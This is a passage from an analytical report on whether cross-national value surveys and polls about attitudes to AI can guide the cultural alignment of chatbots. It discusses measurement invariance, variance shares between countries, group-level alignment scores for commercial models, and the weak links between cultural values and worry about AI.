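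Each side has left something unanswered. Bratt notes that Meuleman and colleagues cite evidence of bias in individuals' scores but don't address the claim that averaging removes it. Averaging doesn't remove errors shared by a whole country, however, as Sokolov had already explained. Welzel's side has shown that a failed test can be a false alarm, but correlations with outside measures don't provide a way to tell when it is.

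### How much correction changes the results

Bratt checked whether correcting the scores makes any difference. He used answers from 546,954 people in 39 countries, collected in 11 rounds of the European Social Survey from 2002 to 2024. Three questions measured trust in other people, and three measured trust in parliament, politicians and the legal system.

Within each round, simple country averages correlated with scores corrected by alignment at 0.994 to 0.999 for trust in other people and 0.983 to 0.998 for political trust. Even the average of a single question had a correlation of at least 0.96 with the corrected scores.

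Simple averages made the results look too certain. In the latest round, the confidence intervals for political trust overlapped for 5.5 per cent of country pairs with simple averages and for 10.1 per cent after correction. Someone using the simple averages would see clear differences between some countries that may not differ.

Simple and corrected scores also mostly agreed in comparisons over time within a country, but for political trust in Belgium their correlation was only 0.79. Bratt therefore recommends simple averages for describing countries, provided researchers check them against another method.

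His data also include a case where the test missed a real problem. During the pandemic, nine of 31 countries replaced interviewers with questionnaires that people filled in themselves. Reported trust fell in those countries and recovered when the interviewers returned, while there was no similar fall in countries that had kept their interviewers. Yet the test found fewer differences in loadings and intercepts in that round than in the rounds before and after.

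Trust in Europe is a much easier case than autonomy worldwide. The six trust questions fitted the expected pattern in every round, people answered on scales from 0 to 10, and the survey follows strict common procedures. The alignment method needs data like these because it assumes that the same questions reflect the same attitude everywhere. The autonomy questions did not meet that assumption, so there are no trustworthy corrected scores to compare with the simple averages.

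Results can be worse outside Europe even when the basic pattern holds. *The Fragility of Global Comparisons of Perceived Scientist Trustworthiness* reanalyses a survey in 68 countries and regions that passed the first two levels of the test but not the third. Alignment gave usable results for only two of the four aspects of trustworthiness (competence and openness), and 62 countries and regions changed rank. A move of one place counts as a change, so this number doesn't show how serious the errors were. It is still a reason not to give a model a country's exact rank.

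### Choosing what to use

A developer who wants to show that people disagree needs much less comparability than one who wants a number for each country. Even if translation and answering styles account for 20 points of the gap between Nigeria (5 per cent) and Sweden (79 per cent) on whether divorce is justifiable, the two populations still disagree, which is a reason for a model meant to reflect the range of views to present both. But if the developer wants a model to call divorce justifiable in exactly 5 per cent of its answers to Nigerians, a five-point error would double the target or reduce it to zero.

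A single survey question is the best choice when it closely matches what the user is asking, such as a question about children's obedience when a parent wants advice. Researchers can't test a single question for invariance, so they should allow for a larger error.

That allowance leads to a rough ordering of countries. Suppose a developer judges, without having measured it, that translation could shift any country's figure for obedience by up to ten points in either direction. Two countries would then have to differ by more than 20 points, plus three or four for sampling error. Nigeria (58 per cent) still ranks above Indonesia (32), but the order of Indonesia and the United States (21) is uncertain, as is that of the United States and Japan (3). This is enough to decide where strong disagreement about obedience is likely and a model should ask about a family's expectations before giving advice.

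Another choice is to keep only the part of an index that is comparable. Sokolov recommends reproductive choice as the main indicator of differences in emancipative values. Developers could use it to check whether a model's answers on divorce, abortion and homosexuality shift in the right direction when a user asks for a particular country's perspective. Its country averages correlate at 0.92 with the whole index, but it can't stand in for autonomy in general. South Korea, for example, has a high autonomy score but low acceptance of divorce.

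Approximate methods such as the alignment method suit researchers who want to compare an attitude across many countries and have several questions that show the same basic pattern in each one. They can rank the countries by corrected score and compare that ranking with one based on a model's answers for the same countries. But the corrected scores have no natural unit and depend on the dataset. A score of 0.3 doesn't translate into a percentage of people, so developers can't use it directly to set a distributional target.

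Some researchers instead drop the countries that fail. That may help a study of the remaining countries, but it is a poor solution for a chatbot with users everywhere. People in the dropped countries would still use the chatbot, and its developer would have discarded the evidence about populations that may differ most from the rest.

Comparisons within one country avoid most of these problems, though translation can still matter where people speak several languages, and groups can differ in how they use a scale. Such comparisons suit a model that serves a single country and has to represent its young and old, or its religious and secular people. Researchers can also repeat a comparison in many countries and count how often the result is the same. If more educated people are less likely to name obedience in nearly every country, the pattern is useful even if the size of the difference can't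 be compared across countries.

Comparing individual users from different countries is harder than comparing country averages. In *Beyond Scalar Invariance*, Gregor Sočan shows that two people with the same total score may have different expected attitudes even when the questionnaire passes the scalar test, because scores include random error. A high score is more likely to be partly due to chance in a country where most people score low than in one where high scores are common. A model that gives users a short questionnaire and treats those with equal scores alike would therefore make systematic mistakes, although they can be small.

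Setting a separate numerical target for each country requires the most evidence. The survey answers and the model's answers have to mean the same thing, and the developer needs to know how large the remaining error is. The autonomy scores don't meet this standard, so a developer who wants numerical targets for autonomy would first need better questions.

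## Choosing between countries, social groups and individuals

A country score is an average, and many people in the country are far from it. A developer could instead align a model with people who share the user's education or religion, or with the user alone. How much this choice matters depends on how much people in the same country differ.

### How much of the variation lies between countries

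The variance of a set of answers is their average squared distance from the mean. It splits exactly into two parts: how far the country averages lie from the overall average, and how far people lie from their own country's average. The between-country share, which statisticians call the intraclass correlation, is:

share = *V*<sub>between</sub> / (*V*<sub>between</sub> + *V*<sub>within</sub>)

Suppose three people in country A answer 2, 4 and 6, and three people in country B answer 4, 6 and 8. The country averages, 4 and 6, are each one point from the overall average of 5, so the variance between countries is 1. Within each country, the squared distances from the country average are 4, 0 and 4, so the variance within countries is 2.67. Differences between countries therefore account for 1 / (1 + 2.67), or 27 per cent, of the total variance.

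The same method works for percentages. Across Nigeria, Indonesia, Mexico, China, South Korea, Japan, the United States and Sweden, counted equally, country accounts for 9 per cent of the variation in whether people named independence as a quality for children, 26 per cent for obedience and 38 per cent for whether they consider homosexuality justifiable. These eight include some of the most extreme countries, so the worldwide shares are probably lower. The World Economic Forum's *Do you culturally stereotype your colleagues?* (2016) describes an analysis of decades of value surveys that put the share at 16 to 21 per cent. The share for willingness to take risks was 9 per cent.

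A share of 10 per cent leaves countries very similar. If the total variance is 1, the standard deviation between countries is √0.10 = 0.32 and the standard deviation within them is √0.90 = 0.95. Take one country that is a standard deviation above the average of countries and another that is a standard deviation below it. Their averages are 0.63 apart, which is *d* = 0.67 when measured in standard deviations within a country. If answers follow a bell curve in both countries, the curves overlap by:

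overlap = 2Φ(−*d*/2) = 2Φ(−0.33) = 0.74

Here Φ(*z*) is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. So the two countries' distributions of scores still overlap by about 74 per cent. If you picked one person at random from each country, the person from the lower-scoring country would have the higher score about 32 per cent of the time.

Hanel, Maio and Manstead (2018), in *A New Way to Look at the Data*, calculated such overlaps for 86,272 people in 60 countries, using 22 measures from the sixth wave of the World Values Survey. On average, two countries overlapped by 84 per cent, two religious denominations by about 90 per cent, and groups that differed in income, education, age or gender by 96 or 97 per cent. Country therefore distinguished people better than any of the other categories, though not by much. The big exception was sexual morality, where the overlap between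 Pakistan and the most permissive countries, the Netherlands and Sweden, fell as low as 6 per cent.

The comparison somewhat favours country because Hanel and colleagues pooled each social group across the world. If education made people more permissive in some countries and less so in others, the effects would cancel out in the pooled figures.

### Whether nations are units of culture

Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, tested whether people in the same country agree enough for their values to count as a shared culture. They used responses to Schwartz's long questionnaire from students and teachers in 67 countries, responses to his short one from representative samples in 19 European countries, and World Values Survey data from 62 countries. Values varied far more within countries than between them. People nearly everywhere placed high importance on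 values associated with autonomy, good relationships and competence. Conformity was the only value on which people agreed within countries and differed between them, as one would expect of a national culture.

The exception is relevant to a developer because conformity includes obedience. A user's country is a better clue to their views on obedience than on independence, as the shares of 26 and 9 per cent also suggest.

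Akaliyski, Welzel and colleagues (2021), in *On “Nationology”*, defend nations as units of culture. They argue that culture belongs to groups, so studying differences between individuals is the wrong way to find it. They also argue, as Welzel and Inglehart did for emancipative values, that averaging removes random error. They compare national culture to a gravitational field, with individuals scattered around the nation's centre. When they averaged World Values Survey answers by town or region, country accounted for most of the remaining variation, and ethnic, linguistic and religious groups explained almost nothing more.

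An invented example shows how averaging produces this result. Say that 10 per cent of the variation is between countries, 2 per cent is between towns in the same country and 88 per cent is between people in the same town. Averaging 100 people per town shrinks the last part to 0.88. The country share is now:

10 / (10 + 2 + 0.88) = 78 per cent

Both figures come from the same answers. The 10 per cent measures how well country predicts a person's answer, and the 78 per cent measures how well it predicts a town's average. A school system that must choose one setting for everybody may care more about the second figure. A chatbot answers individuals, so its developer should care more about the first, though measurement error makes that figure somewhat too low.

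Small differences between countries also add up across questions. Suppose two countries differ by 0.4 standard deviations on every question, about the average that Hanel and colleagues found, and that a person's answers are otherwise unrelated. The distance between the countries then grows with the square root of the number of questions, *k*, and the best possible guess about which of the two countries a person comes from is right with probability Φ(0.4√*k* / 2):

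| Questions answered | Combined distance | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 58% |
| 10 | 1.26 | 74% |
| 50 | 2.83 | 92% |

Real answers are correlated, so it would take more questions to do this well. But the principle helps explain how PLURAL, a method for training models on survey answers, could guess respondents' countries with 89.4 per cent accuracy.

Predicting a person's answer from their country is much harder than predicting their country from their answers. If differences between countries account for 10 per cent of the variance in answers to a question, knowing a user's country reduces the typical error in predicting their answer by only 5 per cent, from 1 standard deviation to √0.90 ≈ 0.95. A chatbot would have to make this kind of prediction, since most users ask about one thing at a time.

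### How country and social group relate to models' answers

Most comparisons between models and survey respondents group people only by country. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, compared country with 15 social characteristics, including education, income, occupation and religion. They used European Social Survey answers from 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel, collected in 2023 and 2024. They weighted each country's sample to match its population but didn't give larger countries more weight.

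They put 47 questions on values and opinions to ten commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and DeepSeek. Each model received every question 20 times, in English, and the researchers used its most common answer. They dropped questions that any model refused every time, many of which were controversial. For each remaining question, they compared the person's answer with the model's:

score = 1 − |person's answer − model's answer| / number of answer options

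If a person answers 2 and the model answers 4 on a five-option scale, the score is 1 − 2/5 = 0.6. A person's alignment score is the average over all questions.

The average respondent's score ranged from 0.581 for GPT-5.5 to 0.745 for Claude Opus 4.7. This doesn't mean that Opus 4.7 represents Europeans best. It tended to choose the middle of the scale, which is never very far from anybody's answer. The gaps between groups are more informative, because they stayed stable when the researchers resampled the models' answers. In each row of this table, the first group was closer to the models on average:

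| Groups | Gap in alignment score |
|---|---|
| Sweden and Bulgaria | 0.0896 |
| Protestants and Muslims | 0.051 |
| People most and least comfortable with their household income | 0.0385 |
| Women and men | 0.0095 |

On a five-option scale, the gap between Sweden and Bulgaria is almost half a step per question. Scores also rose with education, with a noticeable jump from master's degrees to doctorates. Non-religious people scored higher than religious people. Wightman and colleagues suggest that questions about gay rights and gender equality may explain part of this, since most models either give answers that support equal rights or refuse to answer. But people who lived on farms or in the countryside scored higher than people in big cities, which does not fit the idea that models favour an urban elite.

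Countries might differ only because some have more graduates or fewer religious people. To check this, the researchers reweighted the respondents so that every country had roughly the same mix of the 15 characteristics. This barely reduced the differences between countries. For Claude Opus 4.6, the standard deviation between country averages fell from 0.0315 to 0.0294, and for most other models it fell by even less. Reweighting didn't fully equalize the religious mix across countries, so religion may still account for some of the remaining gap.

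The researchers then tried to predict each person's alignment score. Country alone explained 7.3 per cent of the variation for Mistral Large, 27.8 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6, and between 15 and 22 per cent for the other models. For every model, country explained about as much as the 15 characteristics combined, or more. Country and the characteristics together explained between 27.8 per cent (DeepSeek V4) and 42.8 per cent (Claude Opus 4.7), leaving more than half of the variation unexplained for every model.

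These figures measure how far people's answers are from a model's, not from one another's. If a model answers 3 on a five-point scale, people who answer 1 and 5 get the same score although they disagree completely. Each score is also an average over dozens of questions, so country predicts it better than it would predict a single answer.

#### Why the choice of questions matters

When the researchers used only the 21 questions from Schwartz's questionnaire, country alone explained much less of the variation than before for the OpenAI, DeepSeek and Mistral Medium models, and much less than the social characteristics did. But for Claude Opus 4.6, country was still far more informative.

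Schwartz's questions are about general priorities, such as making one's own decisions or following rules. The other questions in the set are about practical and political matters, such as whether gay couples should be allowed to adopt and whether businesses should be fined for paying women less. Wightman and colleagues think answers to these other questions may reflect a country's political climate and media. Two people who value independence equally could disagree about adoption by gay couples because they have lived through different public debates.

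A developer who looked only at general values might therefore conclude that countries hardly matter, and misjudge how people will react to advice about divorce or a gay son. Looking only at political questions might lead the developer to exaggerate how much people's basic values differ. It makes sense to choose the questions first, based on what users ask the model, and then decide whether grouping people by country is useful.

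### What each choice costs

#### Country

Country is the easiest unit to use because the data exist, the samples are large enough, and anyone can check a model against published percentages. The main drawback is stereotyping. In Nigeria, 58 per cent of people named obedience as an important quality for children, so a model that assumed this of every Nigerian would be wrong about roughly two in five of them. The developer must also decide what to do about migrants. For a Nigerian in Stockholm, the Nigerian and Swedish averages may both be poor guides.

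#### Demographic group

Dividing a national sample into smaller groups soon leaves too few people in each for precise estimates. Suppose a survey has 1,200 respondents in a country, and a developer divides them by two sexes, three age groups, three education levels and four religious groups. That makes 72 groups with an average of about 17 people each. A percentage based on 17 people has a margin of error of up to 24 points, compared with about three points for the whole sample.

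The Ghent results suggest a way around this problem. A model that included combinations of characteristics, such as being both young and religious, predicted alignment scores only slightly better than one that added up the separate effects. A developer might therefore estimate the effect of education from all countries together and add it to each country's average. But this result concerns Europe and people's distance from AI models, so it may not hold for values in the rest of the world.

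Group labels also invite stereotypes, because educational and income groups overlap so much. They are more useful for checking whether a model serves some people worse than others. A developer can do this with survey data, as the Ghent researchers did, without guessing anything about a particular user.

#### Groups with high internal agreement

Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *DVMap*, try to avoid misleading averages by using only groups whose members agree. They describe each respondent in the seventh wave of the World Values Survey by 11 attributes, including country, religion, income, occupation and whether the person has children. They then measure disagreement among people with identical profiles by the Shannon entropy of their answers:

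*H* = −Σ *p*<sub>i</sub> log *p*<sub>i</sub>

Here *p*<sub>i</sub> is the share of respondents who gave answer *i*. If everyone gives the same answer, *H* is 0, and if two answers each get half, *H* is 0.69 (using natural logarithms). The researchers discarded a profile's answers to a question whenever *H* was above 0. This gave them a dataset of 56,152 examples covering 16 questions in ten countries.

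The agreement test is weaker than it sounds because only about 32.8 per cent of the samples share a profile with another sample. The rest come from people with a unique combination of attributes, who pass automatically because they have nobody to disagree with. Most of the groups therefore have only one member. The test removed about 9.2 per cent of the samples, so if both percentages refer to the same total, it removed more than a quarter of the samples that could have failed.

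In training, the model receives a profile and a question, reasons about which attributes matter, compares the options and picks one. It gets a reward if it picks the respondent's answer. On profiles not used in training, a Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters reached 48.6 per cent accuracy, about the same as GPT-4o (48.5 per cent), which had no such training. Training raised a smaller Qwen3 model's accuracy from 44.3 to 47.9 per cent. When the researchers kept the groups that disagreed and used their majority answer, the smaller model reached 46.5 per cent, so the agreement filter added only 1.4 points.

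Even with 11 facts about a person, the best of these models got more than half of the answers wrong. Accuracy was lowest on the questions that divide people most, where a wrong guess is also most likely to annoy the user. The test examples had passed the same filter as the training data, so accuracy for people who disagree with others like them could be even lower.

Describing a person by more attributes doesn't rule out stereotyping, as one of the researchers' examples shows. The untrained model inferred from a Chinese woman's education and lack of religion that she didn't care much about making her parents proud. The trained model inferred from Confucian culture that she did. Both models generalised about people like her, and the trained model happened to be right.

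#### The individual user

An AI assistant can ask users about their values instead of guessing. A parent, for example, can say how much obedience matters at home. But a record of someone's views on religion, homosexuality or the government could leak or reach the authorities, which is especially dangerous where same-sex relationships are a crime. Models that rely on detailed demographic profiles carry the same risk because they require the user's religion and income. Developers can reduce the risk by limiting questions to what the current request requires and not storing the answers.

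Following each user's values also means giving up a common standard. Two separated parents who ask about the same child could each hear that their own approach is right. Outsiders would find it harder to check the model because they would have no single target to compare its answers with. Individual values are therefore a good guide for decisions that mainly affect the user, such as whether to accept a risky operation. When a decision affects other people, the developer also needs rules that don't change with the user.

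## Checking whether general values predict attitudes to AI

Value surveys cover topics such as children, religion and government, but a developer may also need to know how people feel about AI. If populations that dislike uncertainty were also wary of AI, for example, a developer could use value scores to estimate attitudes to AI where nobody had polled them. Several large polls from 2025 and 2026 make it possible to check whether general values predict these attitudes.

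### How countries differ

The Gallup World Poll began asking about AI in 2026. Between April and July, Gallup interviewed about 1,000 people in each of 37 countries, according to Begeek's *IA : aux États-Unis, même les usagers quotidiens restent inquiets* (2026). The project, which Microsoft supports, will eventually cover 140 countries. According to Chalfant's *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (2026), more adults reported positive feelings about AI than negative ones in 34 of the first 37 countries. The exceptions were the United States, Egypt and Palestine. Positive feelings were most common in China (90 per cent), Singapore (89) and Kenya (87). Among those who had heard of AI, 74 per cent of Americans and 64 per cent of Canadians said it worried them.

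A Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries in spring 2025 found gloomier attitudes to AI. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports that across these countries a median of 34 per cent of adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, 16 per cent were more excited than concerned, and 42 per cent felt both equally. The share who were more concerned ranged from 16 per cent in South Korea to 50 per cent in the United States and Italy. Pew repeated the survey in 37 countries in 2026, and *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) reports that concern was especially widespread in high-income countries.

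Much of the disagreement between Gallup and Pew comes from what they count. Pew asked respondents to weigh concern against excitement, while Gallup let them report several feelings. The most common was curiosity, which counts as positive even though people can be curious about something they fear.

The World Risk Poll covered more countries than either, but its AI question was asked earlier, in 2019 and 2021. Respondents said whether they expected machines or robots that can think and make decisions to mostly help or mostly harm people in their country over the next 20 years. People in East Asia were far less likely than people in Europe or North America to expect mostly harm, so that difference existed before ChatGPT.

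### Excited and nervous at once

The Ipsos AI Monitor, an annual poll, measures excitement and nervousness about AI separately. In 2026 it covered 23,532 adults in 32 countries. In India, 79 per cent said products using AI made them excited and 63 per cent said such products made them nervous. These figures add up to 142 per cent, so at least 42 per cent of Indian respondents must have said both.

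In the 2025 round, excitement and nervousness about AI did not align closely across countries, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), so countries can't be ranked on a single scale from enthusiasm to fear. China and Indonesia had the highest excitement, with nervousness below 50 per cent. North American and European countries mostly combined less excitement with more nervousness, while India fit neither pattern.

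A developer who asks whether values predict "attitudes to AI" has to specify which attitude, because a value could make people more nervous about AI without making them less excited about it. An index that subtracts nervousness from excitement would give the same score to people who feel both strongly and people who feel neither.

### Comparing uncertainty avoidance with worry about AI

Uncertainty avoidance, Hofstede's score for how far people in a culture feel threatened by ambiguous situations, ought to be a good candidate for predicting nervousness. AI is new, hard to understand and changing fast. Japan and Singapore are close to opposite ends of Hofstede's list, so they make a simple check:

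| | Uncertainty avoidance | Nervous about AI (Ipsos 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 92 | 31% |
| Singapore | 8 | 58% |

The result is the reverse of what the theory predicts. If the Ipsos answers are comparable, a high uncertainty-avoidance score is not enough to make one population more nervous about AI than another. But two countries can't show that uncertainty avoidance is irrelevant, or that it makes people calmer, because any two points lie on a straight line and so give a correlation of exactly 1 or −1. Comparing Greece with Sweden would have supported the theory. Greece scores 112 on uncertainty avoidance and Sweden 29, and in Pew's survey 47 per cent of Greeks were mainly concerned about AI, compared with 31 per cent of Swedes.

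Using every available country avoids this problem. Hofstede published individual scores for 23 of Pew's 25 countries (he scored Kenya and Nigeria only as parts of larger regions). Across the 23, the correlation between uncertainty avoidance and the share of people who are mainly concerned about AI is −0.01. With so few countries, the 95 per cent confidence interval is wide, from about −0.4 to 0.4, so a moderate link in either direction is possible, but a strong one is unlikely, at least with these measures.

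Results from Western countries go against the theory more clearly. YouGov, a polling company, found people in English-speaking Western countries more negative about AI than Western Europeans. Britons and Australians were the most likely to expect AI to destroy more jobs than it creates, at 66 per cent. In Pew's data, an average of 46 per cent of people in the United States, Canada, Britain and Australia are mainly concerned about AI, compared with 38 per cent in Italy, Greece, Spain, France, the Netherlands, Sweden and Germany. Yet the four English-speaking countries average 45 on uncertainty avoidance, while the other seven average 72.

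Gallup's results are similar. In an interview for *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026), Gallup senior scientist Pablo Diego-Rosell named the Netherlands, Canada, the UK, New Zealand, Ireland and Malta as other countries near the top for worry. All except Malta score 53 or lower on uncertainty avoidance.

### Obedience, divorce and AI

The World Values Survey does no better than Hofstede in a rough comparison. Seven of the eight countries in the earlier table on autonomy and authority also took part in Pew's survey:

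| Per cent of adults | Named obedience | Divorce justifiable | Mainly concerned about AI | Equally concerned and excited | Mainly excited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 58 | 5 | 24 | 36 | 20 |
| Mexico | 57 | 30 | 35 | 47 | 13 |
| Indonesia | 32 | 7 | 32 | 49 | 14 |
| United States | 21 | 38 | 50 | 38 | 10 |
| Sweden | 7 | 79 | 31 | 45 | 22 |
| South Korea | 5 | 11 | 16 | 61 | 22 |
| Japan | 3 | 42 | 28 | 55 | 16 |

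Nigerians and Swedes disagree about obedience and divorce as much as almost any two populations, but they differ by only seven points on concern about AI and two on excitement. South Koreans and Swedes have nearly the same autonomy score, based on their answers about children, yet Swedes are about twice as likely to be mainly concerned about AI. Across the seven countries, the correlation between naming obedience and concern about AI is 0.13, but seven countries are far too few to estimate it well.

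South Korea's low figure calls for some caution. South Koreans often chose middling answers in the World Values Survey, and 61 per cent picked the middle option in Pew's survey, the highest share of any country. Some may have picked it out of habit rather than because their feelings are evenly balanced.

### How much a country score could explain

Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro (2026), in *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence*, analysed answers from about 42,000 adults in 29 countries, collected by the International Social Survey Programme (ISSP). About 60 per cent worried that machines and AI would take over many jobs, 57 per cent were uncomfortable with riding in a driverless car, and about half were uncomfortable with a robot operating on them. Differences between countries accounted for only 5 to 7 per cent of the variation in these answers, so country scores can predict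 little of that variation.

The country figures may look too far apart for that to be true, since worry about jobs ranges from 43 per cent in Finland to 82 per cent in the Philippines. But a small share of the variation can produce sizeable gaps. In the usual model of yes/no answers, people's underlying leanings have a variance of π²/3, or 3.29, within each country. If countries account for 6 per cent of the total, the variance between them is:

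*V*<sub>between</sub> = 3.29 × 0.06 / 0.94 = 0.21

The standard deviation between countries is 0.46, the square root of the variance. If 60 per cent of people are worried in an average country, 70 per cent would be worried in a country one standard deviation above it and 49 per cent in a country one standard deviation below. Finland and the Philippines are the extremes, and most countries are much closer together.

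On these figures, even a perfect national culture score could explain no more than 6 per cent of the variation between people in attitudes to AI, because everybody in a country gets the same score. That corresponds to a correlation of √0.06 = 0.24. A person's own values might predict more, but to test this, researchers would have to ask the same people about their values and about AI.

The answers also depend on what the AI is used for. Japanese and South Korean respondents were consistently more comfortable with driverless cars and robotic surgery than people elsewhere, despite their countries' high uncertainty avoidance scores. Americans were more worried than average about jobs and driverless cars but close to average on surgery. Bautista and colleagues suggest that the jobs question is about economic security, while the others are about physical safety and control. Even if a value predicted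 one of these attitudes, it might not predict the others.

### Separating values from income, use and trust

Simple correlations can also mislead because countries with different values differ in wealth, experience with AI and trust in government. A proper test would include all of them in one regression:

*y* = *a* + *b*<sub>1</sub> × values + *b*<sub>2</sub> × income + *b*<sub>3</sub> × AI use + *b*<sub>4</sub> × trust + *ε*

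Here *y* is an attitude such as nervousness, and *b*<sub>1</sub> is the difference that values make among people or countries alike in the other three respects. The Pew, Gallup and ISSP reports don't estimate *b*<sub>1</sub>. Pew relates awareness of AI to income, Gallup relates use of AI to trust and worry, and the ISSP analysis measures the variation between countries but doesn't include a culture score. The reports do show why each control is necessary and why it is hard to interpret.

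**Income.** Across Pew's 25 countries, GDP per head has a correlation of 0.81 with the share of people who have heard a lot about AI. Such a close link makes their effects hard to separate. With just these two predictors, the standard error of each effect is

1 / √(1 − 0.81²) = 1.7

times what it would be if they were unrelated. Values such as the acceptance of divorce tend to go with wealth too, so adding them makes the problem worse. With 25 or 37 countries, researchers could easily find that a value matters in one version of the regression and doesn't in the next.

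In the Gallup survey, people who used AI often trusted it more and worried about it less. Diego-Rosell told Gault that the biggest unanswered question is the direction of this relationship, since using AI may reassure people, or people who are already reassured may use it more. The direction affects how to interpret *b*<sub>1</sub>. If dislike of uncertainty keeps people from trying AI, and unfamiliarity then makes them worry, controlling for use would hide a real effect of values. Even among Americans who use AI every day, 68 per cent said they were worried.

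Poushter and colleagues found that people who are more enthusiastic about AI are also more likely to trust their country to regulate it. The share who trust their country to do so ranges from 89 per cent in India to 22 per cent in Greece. This trust could explain part of the contrast between Asia and the West, but it doesn't explain Singapore, where 81 per cent trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly in the 2025 Ipsos survey and 58 per cent were nervous about AI a year later.

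Diego-Rosell suggested that stress and worry may also affect how people react to AI in places where both are already high. Egypt and Palestine, where negative feelings predominate, might be examples. He added that Gallup's data can't separate feelings about AI from these wider circumstances.

### The Moral Machine experiment

The best-known attempt to link national culture to the choices people want machines to make is *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018), by Awad, Dsouza and colleagues. It describes an online game in which a driverless car's brakes have failed and the player decides which of two groups the car kills. The groups differ in up to nine ways, including their number, age, sex and social status, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. The researchers collected nearly 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

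Because the game varied the groups at random, the researchers could isolate the effect of each characteristic. To take invented figures, if players in a country spared younger groups 70 per cent of the time and older groups 30 per cent, their preference for the young would be 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40. Players nearly everywhere preferred to save humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. But the strength of these preferences varied, and the 130 countries with enough players fell into three broad clusters, which the researchers called Western, Eastern and Southern.

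Some of the variation correlated with culture scores. Players in countries that Hofstede rated as individualistic had a stronger preference for saving the larger group. Players in more collectivist countries had a weaker preference for saving the young, which the researchers connected with respect for older people. Players in richer countries with stronger institutions were less inclined to spare pedestrians who crossed illegally.

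Anyone with an internet connection could play, so the players were self-selected. Most of those who filled in an optional questionnaire were young, male and college-educated. Forty million decisions make the estimates precise for people like these, but not representative of whole populations. The game came in ten languages, but the selection may still differ by country, since the young men who find an online research game in a poor country are probably less typical of its people than those in a rich one. However, age, sex, education, income, politics and religion made little difference to individual choices, which gives some reassurance about the skewed sample.

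The format is a bigger problem because players had to choose who would die and couldn't say that a characteristic shouldn't count. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, added an option to treat people equally, and most people chose it for characteristics such as sex and social status. A country's measured preference for saving executives over homeless people may therefore reflect how its players chose when they couldn't treat the two equally. Real cars also can't reliably detect such characteristics, and in 2017 a German government ethics commission ruled out decisions based on personal features such as age or sex.

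The experiment is still some evidence that culture is related to people's judgements about what machines should do in a narrow, artificial dilemma. It doesn't show that the same culture scores predict whether people trust a chatbot or how they would want it to answer a medical question.

### Problems with the questions themselves

Links between values and AI attitudes could also look weak because surveys measure the attitudes poorly. Questions about AI have the same translation and response-style problems as other survey questions, and some of their own. Before adding AI to its World Poll, Gallup tested draft questions on 48 people in Colombia, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom in late 2025. *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*, by Lau and Nugroho, describes the problems that came up.

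#### What people think AI is

When asked what AI meant, participants usually talked about chatbots and left out things such as search tools, smart home devices and business software. Some South Africans called all AI "ChatGPT". Defining AI abstractly, as what lets computers do things that usually require human thinking, confused people more than it helped. The World Risk Poll's question about robots and machines that can think was similarly abstract, so people answering it may have been thinking of something quite different from a chatbot.

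Gallup replaced the definition with common uses, such as writing text and making images, and the names of AI tools familiar in each country. This should help people understand the question, but respondents in different countries hear different examples. People who hear the name of a popular homework helper might feel better about "AI" than people who hear the name of a tool known for deepfakes.

#### Forced choices

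One draft question asked whether AI made people feel more hopeful or more worried about the future. Participants resisted choosing between the two. An Indian woman said she was "70% hopeful and 30% worried", and a British participant worried about young people's jobs but not about their own. Others felt differently about AI now and AI in the future. Gallup eventually asked separate yes/no questions about each feeling.

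How researchers handle mixed feelings about AI can reverse the order of countries. In the Ipsos survey, Indians are about twice as likely as Japanese respondents to be nervous (63 against 31 per cent), but in Pew's they are less likely to be mainly concerned (19 against 28 per cent). Another 39 per cent of Indians told Pew that they were equally concerned and excited. Adding them brings the Indian figure to 58 per cent, close to the Ipsos result, but the same sum for Japan gives 83 per cent, far above its Ipsos result. Because Japan scores higher than India on uncertainty avoidance, that trait would appear to predict less worry in the Ipsos survey and more in Pew's.

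Comparisons within a country are steadier. In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) compared five American surveys and found that wording changed the percentages considerably, but negative views outnumbered positive ones in all five. In a recent Pew survey, 37 per cent took the middle option and only 9 per cent were mainly excited.

#### People who have never used AI

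Gallup found that many people who had heard of AI but never used it could still give reasoned answers, though this finding is based on only 48 interviews. Gallup skips the attitude questions for people who haven't heard of AI. Suppose, using invented figures, that 95 per cent of adults in one country and 50 per cent in another have heard of AI, and that 60 per cent of those people in each country are worried about it. Worried people then make up 57 per cent of all adults in the first country and 30 per cent in the second, but a table of only those who have heard of AI shows no difference.

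This matters most in poorer countries. In Pew's Indian sample, only 46 per cent had heard at least a little about AI, and 26 per cent gave no answer when asked about their concern and excitement.

#### Online samples

Pew interviewed people at home in India, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria, whereas Ipsos relies largely on online panels. In emerging economies, online surveys tend to reach people who are younger, more urban and more educated than the general population. Stanford HAI cites a University of Melbourne survey of 48,340 people in 47 countries as an example. Its Nigerian respondents were disproportionately urban and educated. The researchers found that the differences between countries remained after they adjusted for age and education, but this adjustment can't represent people who are never online.

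The people whom online panels miss are likely to feel differently about AI. In Pew's survey, people who used the internet almost constantly were more excited about AI than others, and younger people were generally more positive. In Israel, 46 per cent of adults under 35 were mainly excited, compared with 15 per cent of those aged 50 and over. An online sample could make a population look keener on AI than it is. If this bias is larger in poorer countries, it would create a false link between enthusiasm for AI and every value associated with poverty.

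#### A changing subject under a fixed question

Repeating a question word for word normally lets researchers measure changes in attitudes, but AI itself also changes between surveys. Ipsos found that the share of people nervous about AI products rose from 39 per cent in 2022 to 52 per cent in 2025, although the set of countries also changed. In India, the share rose by 14 percentage points from 2024 to 2025. Values usually change much more slowly, so they are a poor explanation for a rise that large.

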